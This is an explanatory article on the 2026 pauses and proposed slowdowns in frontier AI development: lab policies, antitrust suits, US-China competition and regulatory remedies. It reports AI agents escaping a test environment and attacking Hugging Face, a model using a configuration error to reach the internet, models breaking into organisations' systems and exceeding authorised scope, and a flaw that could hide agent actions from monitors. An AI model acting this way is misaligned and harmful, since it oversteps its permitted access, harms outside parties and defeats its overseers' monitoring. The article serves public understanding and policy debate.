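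Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In February 2025, Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk.

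Suppose a new model would help criminals plan a biological attack. Meta would have to stop if no other tool gave as much help, but a rival's release of an equally helpful model could free it to continue. After such a release, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards but not remove them. Anthropic's rule depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is, not on their safeguards. If two companies were level and both followed that rule, neither would stop, however dangerous they thought their models were. The typical leading model has kept first place on Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so a significant lead may be rare.

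A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already use a rival's model, withholding another protects few people and loses its developer sales. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a company that loses control of an AI system during training creates a danger that would not exist if it had stopped, even if its rivals run the same risk.

A company can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches. The post predicts that Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival will refuse to slow down. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which a single careless developer can trigger, a pledge like Anthropic's takes effect only if every developer cooperates.

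### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back in 2026. OpenAI did so after about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the incident. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

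In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found several unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised, according to the Wall Street Journal.

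Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
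|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until August 28 for the second | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | It resumed on October 1 |
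| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index on November 9, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within ten days |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Not clear | Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown |

OpenAI did not visibly suffer from its August pause. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the hold on its largest run ended, and led Epoch AI's index for two months. The company's revenue also appears to have grown. The Business Times reported in mid-August that annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios put it at nearly $70 billion in late September. But growth of around 70% in six weeks is hard to believe, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

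Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, the quarter of its partial pause, and picked up after it released Opus 5.5. The pause probably did not cause the slowdown, because it affected models in training and not the ones on sale. For the same reason, a short training pause would not quickly change how many people use a company's products.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to have lowered a company's rank. If the model would have outscored Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI gave up first place for up to ten days, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have scored. Meta had less to lose from its delay, because it earns most of its money from advertising and did not have the leading model.

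### What the pauses cost

These pauses were too short to show that companies lose little by slowing down. Between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 19 points in 13 months. At that rate, an 11-day pause means about half a point of lost progress, less than the uncertainty in a single score. A six-week pause would mean about two points, and a six-month pause almost nine.

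They were also partial. OpenAI kept selling its existing models and used the September pause to fix weaknesses it would have had to fix eventually. Its staff could still plan experiments, so they may have made up some of the lost time after training resumed.

The pauses also overlapped, as Anthropic had stopped part of its training at about the time OpenAI was holding back its largest run. If two rivals each lose two weeks, neither gains on the other. The events of August are therefore better evidence of what companies lose by slowing down together than by slowing down alone.

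Most of the pauses also followed incidents that embarrassed the companies. A company whose agents have just attacked another business may lose more customers by continuing than by stopping, but it may not have that reason to stop when nothing has gone wrong. Short pauses also don't show how long investors would tolerate a slower pace. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years, and AI developers will have to earn a profit on that investment.

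Anthropic had already given up a longer lead earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its revenue still grew very quickly in those months, mostly from other models. This suggests that a company can delay its best model without immediate commercial harm if its older products are selling well. But holding back a release slows research less than stopping training does, because the company's own staff can keep using the model.

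### A delay without an incident

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

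Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if its security is not good enough by January, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). Smaller research projects have continued during the delay.

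Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment, security and similar projects, after moving dozens in previous months. This may set the company back more than the delay does, because the same team can still start a training run six weeks late, but researchers who have moved cannot work on the next model.

The commercial effect will be clear only when the next model comes out and customers can compare it with its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day. Investors could also have known about the delay already, because Anthropic had said in its October prospectus that it had postponed a training run by more than a month.

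Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The statement in the prospectus makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the statement does not show how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. The delay made very little difference if the company would have needed most of those weeks anyway to finish its data or install chips.

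### Calls for a common pace

Many people inside the companies want a limit that would apply to their rivals too. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

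On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that developers could lose control of their agents. He proposed three steps, which Cheng (2026) sets out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

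Only the first step involves a company acting alone, and it does not limit speed. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities could protect the public from misuse, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes during training. It would also let each company use its best models to build better ones before rivals could study them. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

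On September 29 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits, but Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and lets each company choose its own speed. Audits may still reduce accidents, but a company that suspects its rivals of racing learns nothing from the accord that would make it safer to slow down.

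Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes five principles for legislation. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could require outside tests and audits, and could block models that posed unacceptable risks or weren't secure enough for their abilities.

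Amodei also proposes a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security research.

If a company finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would remove about 8% of the time that the model could spend helping to build its successor, and a 90-day wait would remove about half. Research would slow by less than that, because staff could keep using the previous model. The wait would matter most if AI were improving quickly, because each new model would then be much more useful for research than the one before.

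Congress may be more receptive in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have called for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. They have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, while Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

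### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would keep them behind today's leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that the institute trails OpenAI and Anthropic by about six months. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he said that whoever had the strongest model during a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint about private agreements to slow down. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

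The effect depends on which companies the rule covers. Suppose a leader is ahead by six months of normal progress, and a rule halves the speed of the companies it covers for a year.

| Who slows down | Leader's progress in a year | Follower's progress in a year | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 6 months' worth |
| Leader and follower | 6 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 6 months' worth |
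| Only the leader | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth | None |

If both companies slow down, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs a year to reach the leader's present level. Customers who want the best model would have reason to stay with the leader longer, which supports Bellamy's objection. If the rule binds only companies whose models advance the frontier, followers can catch up, and the leaders could lose more from it than Cohere.

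Amodei's waiting period is closer to the last row, because it applies to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. His other principles would also cover companies near the frontier, and some could be expensive to follow. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that accuses Amodei of protecting large companies. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. A start-up with $200 million in annual revenue could not afford it. A law could reduce this problem by having the government pay for evaluators or charging each company in proportion to its revenue.

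Both sides have money at stake. Perplexity, another smaller AI company, told NPR that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. But smaller companies gain if only the leaders slow down, so their objections to a rule that covers everyone are partly commercial.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (named in the lawsuit as SpaceXAI). They want to represent all paying American subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so customers get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani.

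The Sherman Act bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, for example by producing less. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, as Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) explains. An agreement seems hard to prove from the replies alone, because Altman promised only to admit evaluators and Musk said that research would probably not slow. If each company then chose its own pace, there may have been no illegal agreement.

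SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. In November, a federal judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling did not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

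Lawyers disagree less than the public argument suggests. Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, say companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers it lawful for companies to run joint safety tests and share warnings about threats. Courts judge such cooperation under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits for competition against the harm. But Legal 500 reports that the firm thinks the rule of reason would be a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation, because a promise among rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids.

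In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. If AI companies agreed with each other to slow down and defended the agreement on safety grounds, courts could reject that defense for the same reason.

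The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing antitrust exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection, and recommends that companies involve the government. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao oppose such an exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), whose summary calls the industry's request "a ruse". An exemption for all talks about pace could let companies discuss release dates and prices while claiming to discuss safety. A narrower one could limit talks to dangerous capabilities and waiting periods, and require a government official to attend.

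Legislation would avoid most of this dispute. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that restricts competition, and obeying a legal limit on how fast they develop AI is not an agreement between companies. The White House accord gives the companies no such protection. Legal 500 notes the contradiction in the government inviting companies to regulate themselves together while consumers were suing them for allegedly doing so.

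### China

Trump and his officials argue that an American slowdown would help China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted by Axios. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on new models.

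A short delay would not end the American lead. Amodei estimates the lead at six to 12 months at most, and Epoch AI earlier measured an average of seven. If each 90-day wait set American companies back a full 90 days while Chinese developers kept their pace, three waits would use up a seven-month lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because American research would continue during each wait and Chinese developers, who learn partly from American models, would slow down too.

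A long slowdown would require an agreement that each country could check. NPR reports that Amodei accepts this and says a deal with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* casts doubt on whether anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Satellites could count missiles in the Cold War, but a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions from the outside. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

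The same article describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader would like to pause, but the country behind would use the pause to overtake it. In the model, this problem ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips, which would make it harder for China to exploit a pause. If the model is right, the United States should also show China evidence of dangerous incidents.

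### Remedies for different parts of the problem

Some proposals to reduce racing would make an early lead less valuable. Others would directly limit how fast companies can move, or make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability and open standards | Customers can leave an early supplier more easily | A brief lead may attract more customers |
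| Common speed limit | No company gains by breaking the common pace | Inspectors need to see research inside companies |
| Liability | Developers pay for more of the harm they cause | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Access to internal models | Rivals can learn sooner whether a company has slowed | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| Fewer developers | Each company has fewer rivals | The survivors may compete for a larger prize |

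In September 2026 an American judge in a case about Google's advertising technology ordered the company to let publishers export their data and connect its systems to Prebid, an open standard for selling advertising space, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years. A similar rule for AI could let businesses take their agents' instructions, memory and records to another supplier.

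A portability rule would give companies reasons both to slow down and to speed up. A company that expected to lose its customers as soon as a rival overtook it would gain less from signing them up early. But customers who can move in a day will move more often, so each new model would win more business straight away. Portability would therefore do more to prevent a lasting monopoly than to lengthen the time between releases. If companies hurry mainly because each release brings a few months of higher sales, portability could even make them hurry more.

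Liability makes a developer take into account some of the harm it causes other people. Amodei wants existing liability to remain alongside new regulation, so that a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but says liability is not enough on its own. Courts may also judge carelessness partly by what other companies do. If the whole industry tests its models for only two weeks, it could be harder to convince a court that two weeks was too short.

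In November, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI under California's unfair competition law. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models before harm occurs. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that people could continue to use existing models. A court order against all five companies would impose the same halt on each, but it would not bind other developers.

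A limit on the number of developers would face most of the objections from smaller companies. It would also make antitrust problems worse, since the few remaining firms could coordinate on prices more easily. A government could counter this with price controls or a tax on unusually high profits, but that would leave companies with less money for safety as well as for faster development.

Common speed limits and access to internal models depend on each other. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, let one auditor test all their models and pause if any fails, or pause because the law requires it. All four require someone to test the models and tell others the results. A single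 auditor could also tell each company that its rivals had stopped, without revealing the rivals' methods.

Evaluators do not yet have that much access. Mowshowitz says the companies have given them access, but not to everything an employee could see, partly to protect intellectual property. In October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times the evaluators had not checked the repairs. To enforce a 90-day wait, evaluators would also need records of when each model finished training and which research projects used it afterwards.
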